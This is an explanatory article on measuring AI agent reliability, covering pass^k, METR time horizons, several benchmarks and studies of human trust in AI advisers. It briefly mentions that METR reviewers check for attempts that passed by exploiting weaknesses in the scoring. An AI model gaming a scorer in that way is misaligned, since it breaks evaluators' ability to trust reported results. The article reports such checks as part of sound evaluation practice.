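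The models handled broken tools better than reworded requests. Some were noticeably less accurate when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A benchmark that repeats one fixed wording would miss this, however many attempts it included.

### Easy questions in families of four

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests repetition and variation together. Its benchmark, which Google released on 24 November 2026, has 544 text and image prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to look at a group of coffee mugs and count how many of those in front have no steam rising from them (four). In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

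The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, the benchmark's strictest measure, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. The weakest of the models that Kelly and colleagues plotted scored 18.6%, even though it almost always got at least one correct answer in a family.

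Family pass^4 requires a model to succeed on every attempt at every variation. With four attempts at each of four prompts, all 16 answers must be correct. The scores fit this reading but not a laxer one that requires only four correct answers. Under the laxer one, a model with a 4% error rate would make a mistake at most 16% of the time and so score at least 84%, but one of the top five models scored 80.5%.

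If each answer independently had the same chance of being right, a model with a pass@1 of 97% would get all 16 right 61% of the time. The figure would be 52% for a pass@1 of 96% and 72% for 98%. The top five did considerably better than that, so their mistakes must cluster on particular prompts.

The clustering may be strong. A model with a pass@1 of 97% that always got one prompt wrong in some families and made no other mistakes would score 88%, close to the actual average of 85.8%. Much of the gap between 97% and 86% could therefore come from prompts that a model gets wrong nearly every time. Asking again wouldn't help with those, and a majority vote would confirm the wrong answer. A user with a new photograph of coffee mugs also can't tell whether it is one that the model nearly always gets wrong.

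Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The exam's designers selected questions that had already caused a failure, so the results don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. They tried each original question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that each model had a 3% chance of failing would be kept 46% of the time, compared with 2% for a question that each had a 0.1% chance of failing. The designers also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. The same models would presumably do better on an ordinary sample of easy questions.

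The filter also makes comparisons between models slightly unfair. Some questions got in because one of the five models had an unlucky attempt. The failure counts against that model but is little evidence of how newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, would do.

### Closing the books

Other tasks are much harder and require professional training. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) gave nine models 160 accounting tasks set in ten invented companies, each at the end of a month. Mercor, which builds tests for AI models, made the benchmark with Ramp, a financial software company, and 42 accounting experts worked on it.

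Each task has a list of criteria, 13.7 on average, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. In a published example, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to find mistakes in a law firm's records of costs paid on behalf of clients. It checked the balances correctly and noticed $2,950 of mislabelled entries, but missed the main error, $23,500 of lawyers' fees recorded in the wrong account. It met 11 of the 24 criteria, so the attempt failed.

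Every model attempted every task eight times:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% |

Each column has a different winner, though the margins are tiny. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on pass^8 comes down to about four tasks against three.

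If all the tasks had been equally hard for Fable 5, its pass@8 would have been 55% and its pass^8 about one in 150 million. The actual figures were 20.1% and 1.9%, because it failed all eight attempts at most tasks and succeeded on all eight at a few. On the tasks it solved at least once, it succeeded 47% of the time on average, and it succeeded on every attempt at only about one in ten of them. An accountant who has seen Fable 5 complete a task correctly shouldn't assume that it will get next month's version of the task right.

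These low scores come from tasks selected for difficulty, so they don't describe accounting work as a whole. The designers started with 599 tasks, found that leading models did too well to be told apart, and kept only the companies with the hardest tasks. On 93 of the remaining 160 tasks, no model fully succeeded in any attempt. Some of those 93 may be faulty, but probably not most, because independent experts who solved 20 tasks from scratch disagreed with the official answer on one.

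### Is pass^k too harsh?

A passenger who asks an agent to change a flight needs only that attempt to succeed, and the chance that it does is p, the agent's success rate on that task. It makes no difference to the passenger whether seven other attempts at the same request would also have worked. A low pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, therefore makes the agent sound worse than it is for this passenger. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of only 43%.

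Flaws in a benchmark also lower pass^k, sometimes by more than they lower pass@1. If the errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks had made all 24 impossible, a perfect agent would have scored 52% on both measures. But a flaw that appears in only some attempts lowers pass^k more. If the simulated customer gives the agent wrong information in one conversation out of 20, a perfect agent has a pass@1 of 95% but a pass^8 of 66%. Yao and colleagues did trace four of the 40 failures they examined to faulty instructions for the customer.

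An unreliable checker has the same effect. If it accepts a share s of correct results, and its errors are independent, even a perfect agent's pass^k can't exceed s^k. The language model that marked the accounting tasks recognised 97.4% of the criteria that human experts considered met. If its errors were independent, a correct answer to a task with 14 criteria would get full marks only about 70% of the time, and eight correct answers in a row would all get full marks only about 5% of the time. The true effect is surely smaller, because a judge will tend either to misread a given criterion repeatedly or to read it correctly every time. Still, some of the gap between pass@1 and pass^8 on that benchmark may come from the judge. Benchek and colleagues expect judging errors to have little effect on the models' ranking, which is plausible, but the pass^8 scores could still be inaccurate.

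Pass@1 already gives the number of failures to expect, so pass^8 isn't needed for the usual reason, which is that a company handles the same request thousands of times and can't accept an agent that only sometimes gets it right. If an agent has a pass@1 of 90% on a shop's requests, 10,000 requests will produce about 1,000 failures, whatever its pass^8.

Pass^k also helps show whether failures are concentrated in certain kinds of request or spread across all of them. If the agent handles nine of the shop's ten kinds of request perfectly and always fails at the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%, and the shop can send the tenth kind to its staff. If the agent has a 90% chance of success on every kind, its pass^8 is 43%, and the shop would have to check every conversation unless the agent could identify its own mistakes.

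Consistent success matters more when no one checks an agent's work before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it acts alone. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion, but a passenger whose booking an agent has wrongly cancelled may not find out until they reach the airport.

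For a company that does let an agent act alone, eight attempts are a lenient test. A request that the agent handles correctly 99% of the time will pass all eight attempts 92% of the time, but will still go wrong for about ten customers in every thousand. Eight successes out of eight are also weak evidence about any single kind of request. The reasoning that put an upper limit on p after a run of failures also gives the lowest plausible p after n successes in a row, which is 0.05^(1/n). For n = 8 that is 69%, and at that rate the agent would fail 310 customers in every thousand. To be confident of a success rate of at least 99% on one kind of request, the company would need 299 successes in a row.

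## METR's time horizons: task length at a 50% success rate

AI agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks because they have more chances to go wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this pattern to summarise a model in one number, its time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

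### From timed people to a curve

METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two existing collections and on 66 new, shorter ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure METR has used since. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

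Each model then makes six independent attempts at every task. A program scores them, and reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the success rate is one half. The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and b that best fit the model's results, and also uses the resulting curve to find an 80% horizon.

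In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original paper.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task collection had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

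The human completion times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

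### What "27 hours" leaves out

News reports often omit the success rate. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, opens by saying that the best models can complete tasks that would take an expert about a working week. Neither the headline nor the opening mentions 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) passes on a warning that people often misinterpret the plot, but describes it as showing the length of tasks that models "could successfully complete".

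A manager who reads such a report might give a model ten 27-hour tasks and plan on ten finished results. The model would complete about five. If the manager picked the tasks at random from METR's collection, the chance of the model completing all ten would be about 0.1%.

METR points out that the 27-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so an employee who already knows the code might need much less than 27 hours. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than as a 1,000-hour task.

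### Half the tasks, or half the time?

A 50% success rate at a given task length could mean that the model always solves half the tasks and always fails the other half, or that it has a 50% chance of solving each one. Both cases produce the same fitted curve and the same pass@1.

METR gives a model several attempts at each task, so its results can show whether a 50% success rate comes from succeeding about half the time on every task or from always succeeding on some tasks and always failing on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, only 3% of the tasks would have given the same result in all six attempts.

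Suppose the mixed tasks each had a 50% chance of success, and the others really were certain successes or certain failures. If GPT-5 had just succeeded at one of these tasks, a second attempt would have succeeded 83% of the time. That is much higher than the horizon's 50%, but the user learns nothing until they have seen a first result and can check it. Six successes in six attempts are also compatible with a success rate as low as 61% on that task.

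*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) criticises METR's original study for not analysing variation between repeated runs. The published GPT-5 figures address this gap for one model, and METR's online chart colours each task by its success rate, so readers can make a similar check for other models. The time horizon itself doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

### A constant chance of failure

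Someone who needs more than a 50% success rate has to know how much shorter the tasks must be. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of task time, measured by how long a person would need. Its success rate then has a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 54-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task.

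With a constant failure rate r, the chance of getting through a task of length t is e^(−rt). At the 50% horizon this equals 0.5, so r = −ln 0.5 / horizon(50%). For any other success rate q, the horizon is the length at which e^(−rt) = q, or t = −ln q / r. Substituting for r gives:

horizon(q) = horizon(50%) × ln q / ln 0.5

For a 27-hour horizon, the failure rate is about 2.5% per hour of task time. The middle column below comes from Ord's formula, and the last column uses METR's type of curve with the steepness it had for GPT-5. Neither column contains METR measurements of the models it tested in November.

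| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, as steep as GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 95% | 2.0 hours | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The last row is the least certain. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result. If mistakes made 1% of the short tasks impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach 99%.

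METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, models would go from completing 27-hour tasks half the time to completing them 99% of the time in about 22 months by Ord's formula, or 29 months by the logistic curve.

### Testing the constant rate

Ord's formula implies that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every model. When METR published GPT-5's horizons, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that they were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. GPT-5's success rate therefore fell more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. It failed more often than predicted on fairly short tasks and would succeed more often than predicted on very long ones.

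This doesn't refute the idea for individual tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, but the rate per minute is ten times as high on half the tasks as on the other half. The ratio for the whole collection is then 4.1, because the tasks with the high rate lower overall success even at short lengths, while the others keep it up at long lengths. The tasks that GPT-5 always or never completed suggest that failure rates differ widely between tasks. So even if Ord is right about why agents fail, a single failure rate for a whole benchmark is too simple.

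*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises. It found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. According to Ord's formula, a model with a 30-minute horizon should complete 95% of two-minute tasks, but if those tasks are nearly as hard for AI as the 30-minute ones, it will complete not much more than half.

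The flat stretch also makes horizons harder to compare. By Fithian's analysis, raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies within that stretch, so the ratio of 5.5 may partly result from METR's choice of tasks.

### Mistakes that add up and mistakes that get fixed

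People often make the same argument as Ord with steps in place of minutes. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.98^50). To have a 99% chance of doing so, it would have to average no more than one error in about 5,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but a programmer whose code fails a test usually fixes it and carries on. If the agent repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and the success rate over 50 steps rises from 36% to 90%. Repairing half of them would raise it to 61%. The assumption fits poorly with METR's example of a typical long task, which is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem.

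*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) concludes that an agent's chance of failure rises during a run. In long runs, the average accuracy of a step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered after an error.

The figures don't quite establish that the failure rate rises during a run. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of taking a wrong turn and gets most later steps wrong once it has. Average accuracy will then decline during a run because more and more runs have already gone wrong. Testing for a rising failure rate would require comparing only runs that were still free of errors. A rising rate would also push the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons below 3.1, but GPT-5's ratio was well above that.

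### The same long tasks, three times each

Khanal and colleagues tested how repeated success changes with task length, which τ-bench's short conversations could not show. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each field has 33 tasks in each of four groups, based on how long the task takes a human: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. Ten open models attempted every task three times with each of two agent set-ups, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

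The effect of task length varied widely by field. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A failure rate per hour that holds for one kind of work may therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same models.

These scores give partial credit, so 0.44 doesn't mean 44% of attempts succeeded. In one task, an agent must repair a program that queries its database too often. It earns 0.25 for identifying the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the queries, and the rest for keeping the data intact and passing the tests. An agent could score 0.60 every time and never deliver a working program. Khanal and colleagues used partial credit because the rate of success on all three attempts may be close to zero for every model on the longest tasks.

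The ranking of the models also changed with task length, and some moved several places between the 5-to-30-minute tasks and the longest ones. The strongest models' results varied at least 2.37 times as much from task to task on long tasks as on short ones, while the ratio for mid-tier models was at most 1.26. Khanal and colleagues treat a high ratio as a sign of capability, which makes sense because a model that solves nearly all the short tasks has almost no variation there, so its variation increases greatly once it starts to fail at some of the long ones. A model that fails at most tasks of any length will show little increase.

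The strongest models also had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs. The researchers detected a meltdown when an agent's choice of tools suddenly became more disorderly over five steps. They attribute the meltdowns to the ambitious plans these models attempt. Giving agents an extra memory for earlier steps did not improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks.

### Horizons on real research work

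METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead examined how the company's agents do on its own researchers' work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only about 25% for complex programming of the software that runs the models.

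For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the two curves in the table above predict a success rate of 93% or 86% on a three-hour task. The agents succeeded 46% of the time, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably three hours or less. The comparison is rough, because METR's longest horizon may belong to another company's model, and researchers sometimes set tasks that turn out to be impossible.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is far wider at an 80% success rate. It estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, compared with 26.7 hours for the best models. The 26.7 hours is separate from METR's 27 hours, because it is extrapolated from a different index and refers to an 80% success rate. GPT-5's ratio would suggest an 80% horizon of 4.9 hours, which is about 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, whereas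 Naam's 26.7 hours is about 133 times as long.

Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when graded on the quality of the whole result than when a program checked it automatically.

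## Experiments on how people judge an AI system from a few answers

Someone who watches a model finish a 27-hour task can overrate it in several ways. They may expect the next attempt at the same task to go equally well. They may assume that a model that succeeds at a hard task will succeed at easier ones, although even the best models fail some questions that most people find easy. Or they may fail to notice the model's wrong answers. Psychologists and economists have studied how people generalize from one answer to other questions and whether they notice wrong answers, but they have much less evidence on whether people mistake a single success for a high success rate.

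### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 test tasks, in subjects from law to arithmetic. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey did not name the model.

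For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and asked about those more often. They also used the model to predict beliefs about pairs that nobody had judged. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one, in line with the pattern in the survey. A single failure changed more minds than a single success, which is some evidence against the idea that one success easily sways people.

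When a success did change people's minds, it could mislead them. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem about household saving became more confident that the model could also add and multiply small whole numbers. Llama 2 solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong. The inference would be sound for a person, because a person could hardly solve the economics problem without being able to do the arithmetic.

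This kind of inference can make a better model do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. After trying both, a user gives the weaker model only arithmetic and the stronger one all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the weaker model gets 100 out of 100 right and the stronger one 200 out of 300, even though the stronger model is at least as good on every question.

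The stronger model still produces twice as many right answers, so whether it does worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful (200 − 100 = 100). If wrong answers do more harm than that, the weaker model is more useful.

Vafa and colleagues looked for the same effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's predicted beliefs matched each model's answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 and the small model Alpaca 7B last with 0.466. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 last with 0.379. The second weighting suits a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that it will answer correctly.

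The reversal is tiny. With that weighting, a model's score is almost exactly 100% minus the average probability people would have given it of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. That probability was about 62% for GPT-4 and about 61% for Alpaca. The gap, estimated from 500 pairs of questions, could easily be chance. It seems more important that people would have given each of the eight models, on average, a better than even chance on the questions it failed.

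These are also predicted beliefs, and nobody in the study chose work for a model. All eight models are long out of date, and people have had two more years to get used to AI. The study tests how people generalize from a model's answer on one question to other questions, including from harder questions to easier ones. It treats each question as one that a model either can or can't answer. Vafa and colleagues note that their framework also allows for models whose answers vary at random, but the survey did not ask about a second attempt at the same question.

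### Advisers with a track record

A model's failures can correct a user's opinion of it only if the user notices them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with up to 30 two-choice questions, such as whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that people got about half of them right, no better than guessing.

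After answering all the questions, each participant discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, and could then change their answer. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The last three columns of the table show how many participants then adopted the adviser's answer, according to its record on the first four questions:

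| Experiment | Participants learned the right answers | Adviser always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (420 students) | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (386 adults), AI adviser | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 (386 adults), human adviser | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

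(About half of the 420 students saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and the table leaves them out. The 386 adults include those who played the human advisers.)

The percentages differ so much between experiments partly because the fifth question was chosen differently. In Experiments 1 and 2, it was a question the participant felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

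An adviser's record had a large effect on how persuasive it was when participants learned the right answers after each conversation. Without this feedback, the researchers could not detect a difference in persuasiveness between an adviser that had been wrong all four times and one that had been right all four times. The gap between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3 is small enough to be chance.

The 67% in Experiment 3 is also worrying. Two-thirds of those participants gave up a correct answer they had typically been about 95% sure of when an adviser argued against it. The adviser had answered four out of four earlier questions correctly, which is compatible with a success rate as low as 47%. But the participants were not foolish to listen, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

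Trust in the AI advisers was high from the start. In Experiment 4, they persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with them on the first question, compared with 50% for human advisers. After a perfect record, the AI figure rose only to 90% by the fifth question. That increase was not statistically clear, though a fairer comparison that the researchers made afterwards suggested some gain. After a mixed record, the AI figure fell to 55%.

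People did notice some wrong answers without help. In the conversations without feedback in Experiment 3, advisers won 81% of the early disagreements when they were right and 48% when they were wrong. Yet the participants who had met only wrong arguments trusted the adviser no less on the fifth question. A low opinion of an adviser did not always stop people from following it, either. Participants in Experiment 1 gave the adviser that was never right an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and 61% still adopted its last answer. (They were so unsure of that question that about 40% might have switched by chance.)

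Jones and colleagues test whether people notice wrong answers and then become more careful. Their advisers were told to argue for a given answer as persuasively as possible, true or false, whereas a model that fails 49 times in 50 usually has not been told to deceive anyone. Participants earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations in one session. The students in the first three experiments all attended one university, and in the experiment with other adults, every group received feedback. An adviser that was right "half the time" was right on two questions out of four, so the experiments don't show how people judge a model that succeeds on half of its attempts at the same question.

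### When people see every outcome

People can learn quickly when they find out at once whether an AI was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's statement of which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw whether they had judged correctly. They did this 50 times. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

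The AI was right half the time, but the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy:

| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Within a few minutes, participants learned to allow for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident. Reversed confidence was much harder to adjust to, and 44% of the participants who faced it never learned to use it well.

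The conditions were highly favourable. Participants got feedback after every judgement and a cent for each correct one, and an observer who made perfect use of the AI's confidence could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Real agents' confidence is often a much poorer guide to whether their answers are right. The experiment shows that people can learn to notice wrong answers when they have a useful signal and prompt feedback.

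Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, come closest to testing how people turn successes and failures into a rate. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten rounds of each. After every round, participants saw whether the AI had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. Their rating didn't change in 67.3% of cases.

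To judge whether people revise too little, Biswas and colleagues compared them with a standard formula for learning from successes and failures. If a person starts with the belief p₀ and gives it the weight of S past observations, then after c successes and f failures the new belief should be:

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Averaged over all reports, people changed their beliefs about half as much as they should have according to the formula. Among reports that showed a change, the figure was about 95%, but excluding the others makes people look more responsive.

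Reporting the same estimate after seeing a new answer isn't always a mistake. Someone who starts with a 70% estimate of an AI's success rate, held with the weight of ten observations, should raise it only to 72.7% after a success, and may not bother to report the difference. After a failure, the same person should lower it to 63.6%, a change more than twice as large. This may help explain why participants in the study by Vafa and colleagues revised their estimates more often after wrong answers, since people who already expect success learn less from a success than from a failure.

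On this evidence, people who see every outcome tend to change their minds too slowly, which is nearly the opposite of jumping to a conclusion from one success. But each round used a new question, and participants saw every failure.

### Programmers who felt faster

At work, people often see whether an AI's answer is right but not how the task would have gone without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which this mattered. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

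The programmers predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. They had actually been 19% slower, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119, while the programmers had expected 76. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is much less certain than its direction. Predictions by experts who took no part in the trial were even further off. Economists predicted a time saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

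People can also underrate the help they get. The same paper describes an earlier trial in which programmers hired online did a short, standard task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. They estimated their gain at about 35%.

METR's trial doesn't directly test any of the three errors of judgement. The closest is failing to notice wrong answers, but a programmer could catch every mistake the AI made and still underestimate the time spent catching them. The programmers had no way to compare each task with the same task done without AI.

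The tools in that trial are now old, and newer ones probably do save time. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimate that AI cut task times by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

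Becker and colleagues consider these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

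The programmers may have known roughly where AI would help, even if they were poor judges of how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 12% speed-up on the tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

Later claims are much larger. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents put the gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

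In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), people tried to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight. This is good evidence that better models help more, but the study had no group working without AI.

In May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had compared survey answers with the results of a field experiment on the same people. Programmers may still overrate how much AI helps them, but the evidence comes from 16 people using tools that few of them would use today.

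### One success, or one in fifty

None of these studies varies how often a model succeeds on repeated attempts at the same task. An experiment could show people one success from a model that solves the task either 2% or 90% of the time, and ask them how likely the next attempt is to succeed. Only some participants would also see the failed attempts.

Researchers can compare participants' estimates with those given by the formula for learning from successes and failures. If a participant has no idea of the success rate beforehand, the formula starts from a belief of 50% and gives it the weight of two observations. The estimate should then be (1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 67%, after one success on the only attempt, and (1 + 1) / (2 + 50), or 3.8%, after one success and 49 failures.

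A participant who saw only the success, and took it for the only attempt, would therefore overestimate the model about seventeenfold without making any error in reasoning. Someone who reads a posted solution to an Erdős problem without knowing how many attempts came before it is in the same position. If participants who had seen all 49 failures also answered 67%, the problem would be how people weigh the evidence, and publishing the number of attempts wouldn't be enough to correct it.

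## How to measure and report the success rate a user will meet

Developers, outside evaluators and companies thinking of using a model can all use the same method to produce a success rate that readers can trust. They first choose the tasks and fix the set-up, then attempt each task several times, count every attempt and publish the results task by task. The order matters because a tester who has already seen some results may unintentionally choose tasks or settings that make the model look better than it is.

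### From choosing tasks to publishing results

The tasks should be a random sample of the requests users make. A company that wants an assistant to process expense claims could draw 200 claims at random from last quarter's files. If the mix of tasks is wrong, the score will be wrong, and running more attempts won't correct it. Milletarì and Kundu imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If three-quarters of requests are for the first task, users will see a success rate of 35%, but a test that weights the two tasks equally would report 50%.

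Next, the tester keeps constant everything that could change the model's chance of success, such as the model version, the prompt, the tools, and the time and money allowed per attempt. Even a small detail of the prompt may matter. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each of ten programming problems eight times under one name and eight times under another, with the same set-up otherwise. Its pass@5 was 98.8% under the first name and 79.3% under the second. That gap amounts to only about two of the ten problems, so someone should repeat the comparison on a larger set.

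Finding a good prompt takes trial and error, and the tester should do this on tasks that won't be used for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls failing to keep the two sets apart "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of a benchmark and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. With 200 tasks, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the score, so a company with plenty of old requests would do better to draw an extra sample for tuning.

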